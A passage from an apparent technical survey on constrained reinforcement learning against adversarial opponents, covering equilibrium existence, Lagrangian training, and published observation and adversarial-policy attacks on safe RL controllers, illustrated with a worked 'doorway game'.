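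As a result, the agent can earn different amounts in different equilibria of the doorway game. Suppose the agent always pushes and the opponent blocks in 5 per cent of rounds. The agent earns 1 at a cost of 0.05 and can't do better. The opponent can't do better either, since the agent earns 1 however often it is blocked, so these policies are an equilibrium. In another equilibrium, the opponent always blocks, and the agent pushes in a tenth of the rounds and takes the side route in the rest, which earns it 0.46.

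These two equilibria give different payoffs, which can't happen in an ordinary zero-sum game. If the opponent in the first equilibrium started blocking every time, the agent would exceed its limit and have to switch to a policy that earns less. The opponent would gain from that switch, but the gain doesn't count because the definition of equilibrium covers only one player's change at a time.

An agent can therefore be in equilibrium and still be easy to push over its limit. An opponent whose main aim is to make the agent break its limit would abandon the first equilibrium. Altman and colleagues (2007) note that an equilibrium need not exist against such an opponent.

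### Room to spare

In 2000, Altman and Shwartz proved that a constrained Markov game with finitely many states and actions has an equilibrium in stationary policies, which depend only on the current state. According to *A mathematical programming based characterization of Nash equilibria* (Singh and Hemachandra, 2012), the theorem requires the strong Slater condition. For long-run average costs it also requires irreducibility, which roughly means that play can't get stuck in one part of the state space.

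The strong Slater condition is that each player can meet its limit with room to spare, whatever the others do. For the agent, this means that there is one policy $\pi$ and a margin $\eta>0$ with

$$J_c(\pi,\nu)\le d-\eta\quad\text{for every }\nu.$$

In the doorway game with a limit of 0.1, the side route satisfies the condition with a margin of 0.1. If the limit is zero, no policy can stay strictly below it, so the condition fails.

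An opponent that can force a violation breaks the condition, and with a single cost limit $d$ the converse holds except in one borderline case. If the opponent tries only to raise the agent's discounted cost and the agent tries only to lower it, they are playing an ordinary zero-sum game. Its value $c^*$ is the lowest cost that the agent can guarantee. If $c^*$ is below $d$, the agent has a policy that keeps its cost strictly below the limit whatever the opponent does. If $c^*$ is above $d$, the opponent has a policy that takes the agent over the limit whatever the agent does. In the borderline case, $c^*=d$, the agent can comply but can't guarantee a cost strictly below the limit.

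The borderline case alone can leave a game without an equilibrium. Suppose a blocked agent in the doorway game can no longer yield and has to push, and the agent's limit is zero. Suppose also that the opponent now has its own payoff, which is 1 if it blocks an agent on the fast route, −1 if it blocks while the agent takes the side route, and 0 if it stays away.

No pair of policies in this game is an equilibrium. If the opponent ever blocks the fast route, even one time in a million, the agent must always take the side route. Blocking then only loses the opponent money, so it stops blocking. But if the opponent never blocks, the agent always takes the fast route, which gives the opponent a reason to block again.

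With a limit of 0.1, the same game has an equilibrium in which the agent takes the fast route half the time and the opponent blocks 20 per cent of the time. The agent's expected cost is exactly 0.1, so it can't use the fast route more often. The opponent gets zero on average from blocking, so it has no reason to change.

In the 2008 paper's existence proof, if the other players' policies are fixed, a player's best compliant reply solves a CMDP, which is a linear program (an optimisation problem in which the objective and all the constraints are linear). Kakutani's fixed-point theorem then provides policies that are best replies to each other, as long as best replies don't jump when the other policies change slightly. The proof needs the room to prevent such jumps. With a limit of zero, the best reply jumps from always taking the fast route to never taking it as soon as the opponent blocks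 at all.

*On Approximate and Weak Correlated Equilibria in Constrained Discounted Stochastic Games* (Jaśkiewicz and Nowak, 2022) shows that an approximate equilibrium can exist even when players have no room below their cost limits. The result requires only that each player can meet its limits whatever stationary policies the others use, along with some continuity assumptions. For any $\varepsilon>0$, the game then has policies that exceed the limits by at most $\varepsilon$, and no player can gain more than $\varepsilon$ by switching to a compliant policy. In the modified doorway game with a limit of zero, the agent can take the fast route half the time while the opponent blocks with probability $2\varepsilon$, which gives the agent a cost of $\varepsilon$. This doesn't help under a hard constraint, since the agent still collides occasionally.

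Some theorems assume only that the agent has a reply to each policy of the others that keeps its costs strictly below the limits, instead of one policy that does so against them all. With a single limit the two assumptions are equivalent, by the minimax theorem for the cost game above, but with two limits they are not. Suppose the agent picks Top or Bottom and the opponent picks Left or Right. Top against Right incurs 1 unit of one cost, Bottom against Left incurs 1 unit of another, and both limits are 0.3. If the agent knows that the opponent plays Left with probability $q$, it can play Top with probability $q$, which makes each expected cost $q(1-q)$, at most 0.25. But a single mixture that is safe against every opponent would have to play Top at most 30 per cent of the time and Bottom at most 30 per cent of the time, which is impossible. An opponent that knows the agent's policy can therefore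 always push one of the agent's costs over its limit.

### When the rival can't steer the agent

Knowing that an equilibrium exists doesn't provide a way to find it. In 2012, Singh and Hemachandra knew of no optimisation problem whose solutions are the equilibria of a general constrained Markov game. The classes of game that researchers can solve efficiently all remove some of the opponent's influence.

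In a single-controller game, only one player's actions affect the next state. The easiest case with a one-sided constraint is a zero-sum game in which the constrained agent is the controller and its cost doesn't depend on the opponent. Altman and colleagues (2007) show that this case reduces to a linear program, which computers can solve quickly even when it is large. For a fixed opponent policy, duality turns the value of the agent's best compliant reply into a minimum over state values and a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$. The opponent also wants to minimise that value, so its policy becomes another variable in the same minimisation.

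If the agent's cost depends on the opponent, the program contains $\lambda$ multiplied by the opponent's policy. Both are unknown, so the program is no longer linear and may have local minima that are not the true minimum. The doorway game shows how misleading these can be. Treat each round as a choice among the three plans in the original table, so that the game has a single state. If the opponent blocks with probability $q$ and the limit is 0.1, the program is

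$$\min_{q,\lambda,\varphi}\;\varphi+0.1\lambda\quad\text{subject to}\quad \varphi\ge 0.4,\;\;\varphi\ge 1-\lambda q,\;\;\varphi\ge 1-q,$$

with $0\le q\le1$ and $\lambda\ge0$. The three constraints on $\varphi$ correspond to the side route, pushing and yielding. The solution is $q=1$, $\lambda=0.6$ and $\varphi=0.4$, which gives the familiar value of 0.46. At $q=0.05$, $\lambda=0$ and $\varphi=1$, however, the program gives 1, and no small change reduces it. A search that starts there and moves in small steps would stop at the equilibrium in which the opponent rarely blocks, and would greatly overstate what the agent can guarantee.

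The linear case avoids this problem by assuming that the opponent can affect neither the agent's cost nor the states it visits, so the agent's expected cost doesn't depend on the opponent's policy. This assumption might hold for a robot whose battery use depends only on its own movements, but it doesn't hold for a car avoiding collisions.

Even with these assumptions, the problem gets harder if the players' payoffs are not exactly opposed. Singh and Hemachandra show that finding an equilibrium then means minimising a quadratic function that can have several local minima. Some algorithms reach the global minimum in a finite number of steps, but general-purpose solvers may stop at a point that is not the global minimum.

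### Separate states and a shared cap

In another class of games, each player has its own state, which only that player's actions affect. The 2008 paper by Altman and colleagues uses the example of mobile phones transmitting to the same base station. Each phone has a limit on its average power and influences its own radio channel, for instance by turning its antenna. Its signal interferes with the others, but it can't change their channels. Players don't see each other's states. They don't see their own realised costs either, because those could reveal what the others are doing.

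The zero-sum game with a shared resource cap that Ding and colleagues study belongs to this class. Each player's consumption depends only on its own states and actions. Ding and colleagues developed a learning algorithm for players who don't initially know the transition probabilities.

The algorithm describes each policy by how often it visits each state and takes each action there. In every episode it does the following:

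1. It uses past visits to estimate which of these frequencies are possible, leaving a margin for uncertainty.
2. It moves one player's policy towards lower reward and the other's towards higher reward, charging both players $\lambda$ for each unit of the resource they use.
3. It raises $\lambda$ if their estimated combined use was above the cap and lowers it, though never below zero, if the use was under the cap.

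After $T$ episodes, with high probability, both the regret and the total violation are at most of the order of

$$(|X|+|Y|)\,L\sqrt{T\,(|A|+|B|)},$$

up to logarithmic factors. Here $|X|$ and $|Y|$ are the numbers of states of the two players, $|A|$ and $|B|$ their numbers of actions, and $L$ the length of an episode. Regret adds up how far each player falls short of an equilibrium computed in hindsight. Rewards may change arbitrarily between episodes, but resource use must come from a fixed distribution, because of the impossibility result by Mannor and colleagues.

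The guarantee is of limited use against a hostile rival. Ding and colleagues assume only that some pair of policies leaves room under the cap, which is weaker than the strong Slater condition. If the rival could use up the whole cap by itself, the agent would have no policy with room to spare. The algorithm can still succeed because it sets both players' policies and penalizes both for using the resource. The theorem doesn't cover a rival that ignores the penalty and takes as much as it likes. It also doesn't cover blocking, because in the doorway game the opponent's action decides whether the agent ends up in the contested state.

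### Budgets that must hold at every moment

*Anytime-Constrained Equilibria in Polynomial Time* (McMahan, 2024) studies stricter limits, which require each player's accumulated cost to stay within its budget at every point in every run. The ten-round doorway policy that pushed until its allowance was gone obeyed a limit of this kind.

McMahan proves that just deciding whether any joint policy keeps every player within budget is NP-hard, even for two-player zero-sum games with one state, two actions and whole-number costs. No known algorithm solves every instance of an NP-hard problem in polynomial time (time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size), and most computer scientists believe none exists.

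The difficulty comes from having to meet two budgets at once, as a classic puzzle shows. Take a list of numbers and charge each one in turn to one of two players, each with a budget of half the total. Both can stay within budget only if the list splits into two groups with equal sums. With 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8, the groups are 7 and 8 against 4, 5 and 6, but a list of 50 numbers has about $10^{15}$ possible assignments. The difficulty arises even without conflict between the players. McMahan's proof starts from a problem with one agent and two budgets, then adds a second player that has no influence on the transitions.

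If only the agent has a budget and costs are never negative, it is easy to check whether the agent can stay within its budget against every opponent. An algorithm can work backwards from the last step to compute the smallest total cost that the agent can guarantee from each state, then compare it with the budget. But McMahan notes that earning the most reward within the budget is NP-hard even for a single agent.

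An exact method runs in polynomial time if the number of players is fixed and the costs need only a few digits. It tracks the players' running cost totals and looks for joint actions after which every random outcome still leaves a way to finish within budget. This resembles the deletion algorithm for the robust safe set, except that the players choose their actions jointly. An agent facing a hostile opponent would need the condition to hold for every action the opponent could take.

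For other costs, McMahan lets each player exceed its budget by up to $\varepsilon$. The algorithm rounds every cost down to a multiple of $\varepsilon/H$, where $H$ is the number of steps, so the rounding errors add up to at most $\varepsilon$. With two players, 100 steps, budgets of 10 and an allowed excess of 1, each player's running total has about 1,000 possible values, which makes about a million pairs. Reducing the allowed excess to 0.1 increases this to about 100 million. For a fixed number of players, the running time is polynomial in the size of the game and in $1/\varepsilon$, provided no single cost is extremely large compared with the budgets. If a budget must never be exceeded, a designer can lower the budget given to the algorithm by $\varepsilon$, but the algorithm may then report that no policy exists when one does.

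The policies that McMahan's algorithms find are also correlated, so the players may need a shared random signal to coordinate their actions. His definition of equilibrium ignores any change of policy that would break *any* player's budget. A set of policies can therefore count as an equilibrium even if an opponent could profit by pushing the agent over its budget. This definition may suit players who all accept the same rules, but it leaves out the most serious threat to a constrained agent.

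### Who has to commit first?

An agent that wants a reward of at least $\alpha$ at a cost of at most $d$ has two objectives. This target is achievable if the agent has one policy that meets it against every opponent policy. The opponent can spoil the target if it has one policy that prevents the agent from meeting it, whatever policy the agent uses. *Decidability Results for Multi-objective Stochastic Games* (2016) calls a game determined if every such target, except those exactly on the boundary, is either achievable or can be spoiled.

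In an ordinary zero-sum game with one payoff, every target falls into one of these two groups. With two objectives, some targets may fall into neither. Suppose a coin toss decides whether the agent or the opponent moves, and that player either goes or passes. If either player goes, the agent receives a reward of 1 and a cost of 1. The agent wants an expected reward of at least 0.5 and an expected cost of at most 0.5.

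If the opponent goes with probability $y$ and the agent with probability $x$, both the reward and the cost are $(x+y)/2$, so the agent meets both of its objectives only if $x=1-y$. An agent that knows $y$ can always choose this $x$. But if the agent commits to $x$ first, the opponent can choose any $y \neq 1-x$ and make the agent miss one of them. Watching the opponent's moves doesn't help, because the agent moves only when the opponent doesn't.

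How much the agent can earn depends heavily on who commits first. If the opponent does, the agent can earn 0.5 within its limit. If the agent commits first and must stay within its limit against every opponent, it can never go, because the opponent might always go. The opponent can then pass too, and the agent earns nothing.

Chen, Forejt and colleagues (2013) show in *On Stochastic Games with Multiple Objectives* that such games are not determined in general, even with two objectives. They build on an earlier result about reaching a target with an exact probability. As in the coin-toss game, this combines two requirements, that the probability be at least a given value and at most that same value. As in the repeated games discussed earlier, a policy that stays fixed after training can rely only on what it can guarantee when it commits before its opponent. Adapting to past rounds removes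 this disadvantage only if the limit applies to the average over many rounds.

The gap also disappears if the agent requires certainty. *Solving Qualitative Multi-Objective Stochastic Games* (Graf, Lin and Majumdar, 2026) studies games in which players take turns and the objectives are to reach certain states or avoid others. If the agent wants to achieve all its objectives with probability 1, the game is determined, meaning that either the agent has a policy that does so against every opponent, or the opponent has a policy that prevents it whatever the agent does. Deciding which is the case is PSPACE-complete, so it is at least as hard as any problem in NP. The game may again not be determined if the objectives combine "and" with "or" and mix events that must be certain with events that need only be possible.

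A policy that meets several targets against every opponent may also need memory. Chen and colleagues construct a game in which the agent must reach each of three destinations with probability one third. The agent has to keep changing its probabilities to make up for earlier steps, and no finite memory is enough. The stationary equilibria of Altman and Shwartz are consistent with this, because a policy in equilibrium only has to be a best reply to one opponent policy.

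Chen and colleagues give an algorithm for games that are certain to end. It computes, to any desired accuracy, which combinations of targets the agent can guarantee when it commits first. The algorithm also covers discounted games, since discounting is equivalent to a fixed chance of the game ending at each step.

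## Why does training to a cost limit leave an agent open to attack?

The algorithms in the last section need a complete description of the game. Designers of robots or driving software rarely have one, so they train a neural network by trial and error against whatever opponents they can supply. Training can only respond to the costs that arise against those opponents. An agent may therefore finish training well within its cost limit without having learned to cope with an opponent that could push it past that limit.

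### How training sets the price of cost

According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the most practical way to train a constrained policy is often the Lagrangian method, which adjusts the multiplier $\lambda$ during training. A typical version repeats four steps:

1. The agent plays a batch of episodes with its current policy, while the program records the rewards and costs.
2. Two networks, the critics, learn to predict future reward and future cost. From these predictions the program estimates each action's advantages $A_r$ and $A_c$, which are how much more reward and cost the action leads to than the policy's average behaviour in the same state.
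3. The program changes the policy so that actions with a high $A_r-\lambda A_c$ become more likely.
4. It compares the measured cost $\hat C$ with the limit $d$ and updates the multiplier:

$$\lambda\leftarrow\max\big(0,\;\lambda+\eta\,(\hat C-d)\big).$$

The step size $\eta$ sets how fast the multiplier $\lambda$ changes. When the measured cost $\hat C$ is above the limit, $\lambda$ rises, which makes costly actions less attractive, and when the cost is under the limit, $\lambda$ falls, but never below zero. In *SoNIC* (2024), a method for robots that move among pedestrians, $\hat C$ is the mean cost over the past few episodes.

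Constrained policy optimisation (CPO), which Achiam and colleagues introduced in 2017, estimates at each update how small changes to the policy would affect reward and cost. It then looks for the change that gains the most reward while keeping the predicted cost within the limit. This can correct a violation sooner than building up a penalty over many updates, but the estimates come from the same kind of episodes, so CPO depends just as much on the training opponents.

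### An average over the training opponents

Suppose the agent meets opponent $\nu_k$ in a share $w_k$ of its training episodes. With enough episodes, the measured cost approaches

$$\hat C\approx\sum_k w_k\,J_c(\pi,\nu_k).$$

The update rule keeps this average near or below $d$, but it doesn't keep each term below $d$. The formula also excludes opponents outside the training pool.

In the doorway game, suppose the cost limit is 0.3 and the training opponent blocks 20 per cent of the time. The multiplier starts at 2, with a step size of 0.1. Pushing through a block is then worth $1-2=-1$, so the agent yields. It still takes the fast route, which earns 0.8 on average, compared with 0.4 for the side route. The agent incurs no cost, so the multiplier falls by 0.03 per update and drops below 1 after 34 updates.

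Pushing is now worth more than yielding, so the agent pushes through every block. This raises its cost to 0.2, still below the limit, so the multiplier keeps falling by 0.01 per update and reaches zero about 100 updates later. The agent ends up with a reward of 1, a cost of 0.2 and no incentive to avoid cost.

Against an opponent that always blocks, this agent's cost is 1.0, more than three times its limit. If it stays on the fast route and pushes through only 30 per cent of the blocks, it stays within its limit but earns 0.3 instead of the guaranteed 0.58 calculated earlier. That guarantee relies on the side route, which was never the best choice during training.

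Adding the worst opponent to the training pool may not help. If the pool has one opponent that always blocks and four that never do, the average cost of pushing is again 0.2, which is below the limit of 0.3. The multiplier again falls to zero, and the agent breaks its limit in every round against the opponent that always blocks. The next table shows the best compliant policy for different training opponents under the same limit.

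| Blocks in training | Final multiplier | What the agent learns | Cost in training | Cost if the opponent always blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0 | Fast route, push through every block | 0.2 | 1 |
| 50% | 1 | Fast route, push through 60% of blocks | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| 80% | 0.75 | Fast route and push in 37.5% of rounds, otherwise side route | 0.3 | 0.375 |
| 100% | 0.6 | Fast route and push in 30% of rounds, otherwise side route | 0.3 | 0.3 |

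Only the agent in the last row stays within its limit against every opponent. The multiplier does not reliably predict this. It is higher in the two middle rows, yet those agents still exceed their limits when the blocks become more frequent.

### A price that overshoots

Training may not settle on the mixtures in the table. When the opponent blocks in half the rounds, an agent that always plays its best reply to the current multiplier $\lambda$ pushes every time while $\lambda$ is below 1 and yields every time while it is above 1. Pushing incurs an average cost of 0.5, which raises $\lambda$ by 0.02 per update, while yielding lowers it by 0.03. The agent therefore spends three updates pushing for every two yielding. Over the whole of training it pushes the correct 60 per cent of the time, but each individual policy either always pushes or always yields. If the designer saves the latest policy,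 then against an opponent that always blocks it incurs a cost of 1 if it pushes or earns a reward of 0 if it yields.

Neural networks change more gradually, but they oscillate too. In *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (2020), the cost and the multiplier oscillate a quarter of a cycle apart because the multiplier adds up past excesses and so reacts late. The paper damps these swings with a type of controller that engineers use for motors and thermostats, which makes the multiplier also depend on the current excess and on how fast the cost is changing. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) reduces the oscillation further with a controller that estimates disturbances and compensates for them. Both methods can hold the cost closer to its limit during training, but that cost is still measured against the training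 opponents.

### Why the best policy sits on its limit

The agent that trained against blocks in 20 per cent of rounds had some slack, since its cost was 0.1 below the limit, but usually there is none. *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2022) calls a constrained problem "tempting" if some policy that breaks the limit earns more than the best policy within it.

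Liu and colleagues prove that in a tempting problem the optimal policy's expected cost is exactly equal to the limit. To see why, suppose it were lower. The agent could then toss a biased coin before each episode and follow the tempting policy with some small probability. It would earn more and still comply on average, so the original policy could not have been optimal. (The proof lets the policy use an extra two-valued signal, which can serve as the coin.)

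An optimal agent therefore has no margin for anything that raises its cost. In the doorway game, for example, the agent in the second row of the table pushes through 60 per cent of blocks, so its cost exceeds 0.3 as soon as the opponent blocks more than half the time.

The attacks that Liu and colleagues study change what the agent observes, within a small range around the true readings, but not the environment itself. An agent given false readings therefore behaves like some other policy in the same environment. The optimal policy earns the most reward possible within the cost limit, so any policy that earns more must exceed that limit. This means an attacker can make an optimal agent unsafe by raising its reward. For example, suppose a car earns reward for speed but must stay below a speed limit. If its speedometer reads too low, the car drives faster and earns more reward, but breaks the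 limit. The higher reward also makes the attack hard to notice.

Liu and colleagues tested this on simulated cars, drones and four-legged robots ("ants") trained with the damped Lagrangian method. In the Run tasks, the robots earned reward for speed, and in the Circle tasks, for following a circle that extended beyond the safe zone. One attack chose the readings that maximised predicted cost, and the other chose those that maximised predicted reward. Each result is an average over 50 episodes for each of five trained agents.

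| Task | No attack (reward, cost) | Cost-maximising attack | Reward-maximising attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car-Run | 561, 0.2 | 625, 184 | 625, 184 |
| Ant-Run | 703, 1.3 | 693, 66 | 714, 121 |
| Car-Circle | 447, 1.3 | 248, 39 | 296, 89 |
| Drone-Circle | 707, 4.6 | 153, 24 | 122, 20 |

The reward-maximising attack greatly increased the cost in all six tasks, including the two missing from the table, but it raised the reward in only four. In Drone-Circle the reward fell by more than 80 per cent, which an operator would surely notice. Under the theory, a violation is guaranteed to go undetected only if the attack raises the true reward, and an attacker that relies on a critic's predictions may fail to raise it.

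An older attack, which tries to change the agent's actions as much as possible, reduced the reward but was much less effective at causing violations. Liu and colleagues suggest that an agent doing badly at its task may stay away from the risky areas. As in the doorway game, testing an agent against an attacker that only lowers reward can fail to reveal that other attacks could push it over its cost limit.

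Agents trained under the new attacks were much safer but earned less reward. In Car-Run, their cost under attack stayed below 0.1, while their normal reward fell from 561 to about 500. In Car-Circle, their normal reward fell from 447 to about 270.

### Attackers with less access, and attacks on teams

The attacks by Liu and colleagues require access to the agent's networks. *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (Fan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that needs only 20 recorded episodes of safe behaviour and a copy of the environment to practise in. The attacker uses these to build a model of what the controller avoids and how it acts, then searches that model for harmful readings. The attack caused more cost than every other attack with the same access in 12 of 15 test conditions. In 7 of those 12,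 it also beat attacks that could use the victim's own critics. Many of the victims were agents that Liu and colleagues had trained for robustness, and Fan and colleagues found that training against attacks protected agents inconsistently.

In *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Zhu, Jiang and Kong (2026) attack teams of cooperating agents by altering what some members observe. They coordinate the false readings across these members and account for the other members' attempts to compensate. In a simulated hand-manipulation task with six agents, altering three agents' observations raised the cost of a Lagrangian-trained team from 0 to 21.4. The team's reward rose slightly, from 618.7 to 626.6.

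Random noise of the same size left that team's cost at 0, so passing a noise test is little evidence that a team can withstand a deliberate attack. But for a team trained with a multi-agent version of CPO, noise raised the cost almost as much as the attack did. That team's cost was already 66.1 without interference, and it rose to 128.8 with noise and 129.8 under attack.

Zhu and colleagues argue that safety rules can make a team easier to attack, because agents that coordinate to stay within shared limits become more predictable. Their experiments don't test this directly, since every team they attack is constrained.

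### From false readings to real moves

An opponent in a game usually acts in the same world as the agent but can't tamper with its sensors, so only part of this theory applies. The result about the limit still holds. An agent training against a fixed opponent faces a CMDP, and if that problem is tempting, the optimal policy incurs cost right up to the limit. Any later change in the opponent's behaviour that raises the cost of that policy will then violate the constraint.

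The argument for raising the victim's reward doesn't apply here, because it depends on the environment staying the same. In the second row of the doorway table, the agent earns 0.8 against its training opponent. An opponent that stops blocking raises this to 1 and reduces the cost to zero, so a higher reward is no longer a sign of danger.

An opponent may still find it useful to bait the agent with a tempting opportunity. For example, a racing driver could leave a gap that looks good for overtaking, then close it once the other car has committed. This suits a saboteur better than a rival, because a rival wants to win and is worse off whenever the agent takes the bait and succeeds.

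An opponent's moves can also do more damage than false readings. Liu and colleagues prove an upper bound on the extra cost that false readings can cause. The bound depends on how far the readings are from the truth and how sharply the policy reacts to them. Neither quantity limits the damage when a car pulls across the agent's path, because the car changes the true state.

### Attacks by other agents

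*Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Peng, Zheng et al., 2025) tests attackers that have no part in the victims' task and can only move around in the same environment. The attackers have no access to the victims' rewards or networks. They learn from a separate reward that measures how much they damage the victims and delay their task. Because an attacker observes only its own surroundings, a second network estimates this reward at each step.

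On a simulated highway with three victims, three attackers and two other vehicles, the victims' success rate fell from 100 to 12 per cent. At an intersection with one victim, three attackers and two other vehicles, it fell from 72 to 28 per cent. These are large effects from ordinary moves, but there were as many attackers as victims on the highway and three times as many at the intersection.

The victims learned with standard methods that have no cost limit, so the results don't show how a constrained agent would do. Damage and delay roughly match the two ways a constrained agent can lose, but Peng and colleagues report only the success rate, which doesn't separate damage from delay.

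*Safe Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Highway Driving* (2026) reports that an agent designed for safety had no collisions in normal multi-lane traffic but a collision rate of 13.4 per cent under adversarial disturbances, which the paper describes as forced lane changes. These disturbances are cruder than attacks by an opponent that learns where the agent is weak, so a trained attacker may be able to cause more collisions.

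Czempin and Gleave describe a 2021 study by Kuutti and colleagues in which vehicles learned to cause collisions with driving policies trained to imitate other drivers. These attackers succeeded even when they could cause only collisions that the victim could have prevented, so the collisions were due to the driving policy, not to unavoidable situations.

In Wu and colleagues' robot touchdown game, the strongest opponent in the pool had a net win rate of at least 0.54 against each baseline, including a Lagrangian one. Other direct evidence on constrained agents facing a hostile player is scarce. In 2026, Ganguly and colleagues believed their theoretical paper was the first to study constrained learning against worst-case adversaries whose behaviour depends on the agent's policy.

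### Attackers that learn again

Researchers know much more about attacks in games without cost limits. In 2020, Gleave and colleagues took agents that had learned simulated robot sports by playing against copies of themselves, stopped training them, and then trained attackers, called adversarial policies, against them. The attackers needed only 3 per cent as much training as their victims. In a game where they had to stop the victim from getting past, some attackers fell over and curled into a ball, which made the victim lose its balance.

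Further training against an attacker made the victims robust to that attacker, but a new attacker could still beat them, and the victims played worse against normal opponents. Czempin and Gleave tried training against a whole population of opponents. In Laser Tag, where they used populations of up to 80, attackers generally needed more training to beat agents that had faced larger populations. Every opponent trains for as long as the agent does, so using 80 opponents takes 81 times as much computation as training the agent alone.

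Go, a board game in which programs have long outplayed the best humans, has provided a harder test. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tried three defences: training programs on hand-built positions, training them against one new attacker after another, and changing the type of network. Some defences stopped known attacks, but none withstood newly trained attackers. Most of the successful new attacks belonged to the same class as the old ones, so the programs had learned to resist particular examples but not the general pattern.

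### Could an opponent make the agent timid?

In the attacks described so far, the opponent exploits a multiplier that is too low. The opposite attack may also be possible. An opponent could cause a lot of cost early in training to drive the multiplier up, then benefit from the agent's excessive caution. No published experiment appears to have tested this, so what follows is an inference from the update rule.

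If the cost of a round lies between 0 and 1, the multiplier can rise by at most $\eta(1-d)$ per update and fall by at most $\eta d$. With a limit of $d = 0.3$, it takes more than two zero-cost updates to undo one update at full cost. With a limit of 0.01, it takes 99. With a limit of zero, the multiplier can never fall, so even a brief attack would permanently raise it. Designers who care about safety tend to choose low limits, as *SoNIC* does.

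An agent that adapts quickly would limit the damage. If the opponent in the doorway game always blocks, the agent switches to the side route once the multiplier $\lambda$ exceeds 0.6. Its cost then drops to zero, and $\lambda$ stops rising. The opponent can push $\lambda$ much higher only if the agent learns slowly or can't avoid the cost.

Suppose the agent needs 50 updates to change its behaviour. With a limit of 0.3 and a step size of 0.1, constant blocking raises the multiplier from zero to 3.5 in that time. If the opponent then blocks in only 20 per cent of rounds, the multiplier takes at least another 84 updates to fall below 1. Until then, the agent has no incentive to push and earns at most 0.8 per round instead of 1. If it has given up the fast route altogether, it cannot discover that blocks have become rare, and may earn only 0.4.

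The effect could spread to nearby states if a network sets a separate multiplier for each state. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* warns that such a network may wrongly penalise safe areas near hazards. An opponent that repeatedly caused violations in one place might therefore make the agent avoid the surrounding area as well.

An opponent can exploit the multiplier only if it takes part in the agent's training or the multiplier keeps changing after training ends. *Implicit Poisoning Attacks in Two-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) studies training-time attacks that work through another agent's policy, and a multiplier would be a natural target for them. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes agents whose multiplier changes during deployment. It caps the multiplier at the largest tested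 value up to which the agents kept more than 75 per cent of the return they earned with the multiplier at zero. Such a cap would also limit what an opponent could gain by driving up the multiplier, at least on tasks like those used to set the cap.

Some indirect evidence suggests that early or intense attacks harm learning. Liu and colleagues strengthened their training attacks gradually so that the agent would not become too conservative at the start, but they did not test this choice. Peng and colleagues retrained victims against fixed attackers in the video game StarCraft II. The victims' win rate under attack rose from 0 to 80 per cent, while their win rate without an attack fell from 95 to 35 per cent. These victims had no multiplier, and their retraining never converged, so the drop may reflect poor training more than learned caution.

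The closest work on manipulating a price concerns auctions. A bidder that paces its spending lowers its bids after overspending, so a rival might try to make it overpay early. *Learning to Bid in Non-Stationary Repeated First-Price Auctions* (2025) points out that a pacing bidder's bid depends only on its budget, its multiplier and the item's value, so the rival can also plan ahead. However, *Learning vs. Optimizing Bidders in Budgeted Auctions* (2026) presents a simple pacing rule as resistant to strategic manipulation.

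*Robust Temporal Guarantees in Budgeted Sequential Auctions* (2026) gives a precise guarantee for a similar rule. If the learner has an average budget of $\rho_L$ per round and all its rivals together have $\rho_O$, then over $T$ rounds the learner wins at least

$$\frac{\rho_L}{\rho_L+\rho_O}\,T-3\sqrt T$$

auctions, even if the rivals collude. With equal budgets and 10,000 rounds, that is at least 4,700 wins. If the rivals have nine times the learner's budget, it is 700. The guarantee disappears as their budget grows without limit, and an opponent that can block the doorway at no cost to itself is in much the same position as a rival with unlimited money.

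## What do robust and minimax constrained formulations guarantee?

Training against a pool of opponents keeps an agent's average cost within the limit, but a single opponent may still push it far over. The obvious remedy is to write the worst opponent into the problem itself:

$$\max_\pi\min_\nu J_r(\pi,\nu)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\max_\nu J_c(\pi,\nu)\le d.$$

This is the minimax constrained problem. Its solution is the policy with the highest guaranteed reward among those that stay within the cost limit against every opponent in the class that $\nu$ ranges over. The problem is hard to solve, mainly because the opponent that most reduces the agent's reward may not be the one that most increases its cost.

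### Two worst cases

Change one number in the doorway game, so that an agent that pushes past a blocker earns 1.1 instead of 1. Pushing still costs 1. Two opponents then treat an agent that always takes the fast route and pushes quite differently:

| Opponent's aim | What it does | Agent's reward | Agent's cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimise reward | Never blocks | 1 | 0 |
| Maximise cost | Always blocks | 1.1 | 1 |

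A single opponent can target both reward and cost by minimising reward minus $\lambda$ times cost, but it can miss constraint violations when $\lambda$ is small. If blocking gives this objective a value of $1.1-\lambda$ and staying away gives 1, the opponent blocks only when $\lambda$ is above 0.1. Below that, it stays away and the violation never shows up. Lagrangian training makes this worse because once $\lambda$ drops below 0.1, the opponent stops blocking, the measured cost is zero, and $\lambda$ falls to zero and stays there.

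Even the best choice of $\lambda$ gives a slightly wrong answer. Suppose the cost limit is 0.3 and the agent may choose its plan at random. The best $\lambda$ for a single combined opponent is 0.7, which gives the penalised problem a value of 0.61. The matching policy pushes in 30 per cent of rounds and takes the side route in the rest. It earns 0.61 against an opponent that always blocks, but only 0.58 against one that stays away. The true solution also takes the fast route in a further 3 per cent of rounds, and yields there if blocked. It earns 0.598 against every opponent, at a cost of at most 0.3.

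The penalised problem promises too much because it lets the agent choose last. For a fixed $\lambda$, the two sides play an ordinary zero-sum game, in which the order of the maximum and minimum doesn't matter. For a fixed opponent, the agent faces a CMDP, where strong duality holds as long as some policy has room to spare. Together these give

$$\min_{\lambda\ge0}\max_\pi\min_\nu\big[J_r-\lambda(J_c-d)\big]=\min_\nu\;\max_{\pi:\,J_c(\pi,\nu)\le d}J_r(\pi,\nu).$$

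On the right, the agent knows its opponent and has to meet its constraints only against that opponent. In a repeated game, this is the value Mannor and colleagues found, which an agent can reach by adapting over many rounds. A fixed policy isn't guaranteed to reach it.

### A penalty on the excess alone

Ganguly and colleagues give the mismatch between the two worst cases as the reason why strong duality breaks down in the minimax problem. Their algorithm, RHC-UCRL, uses a rectified penalty instead, which charges the agent only for cost above the limit:

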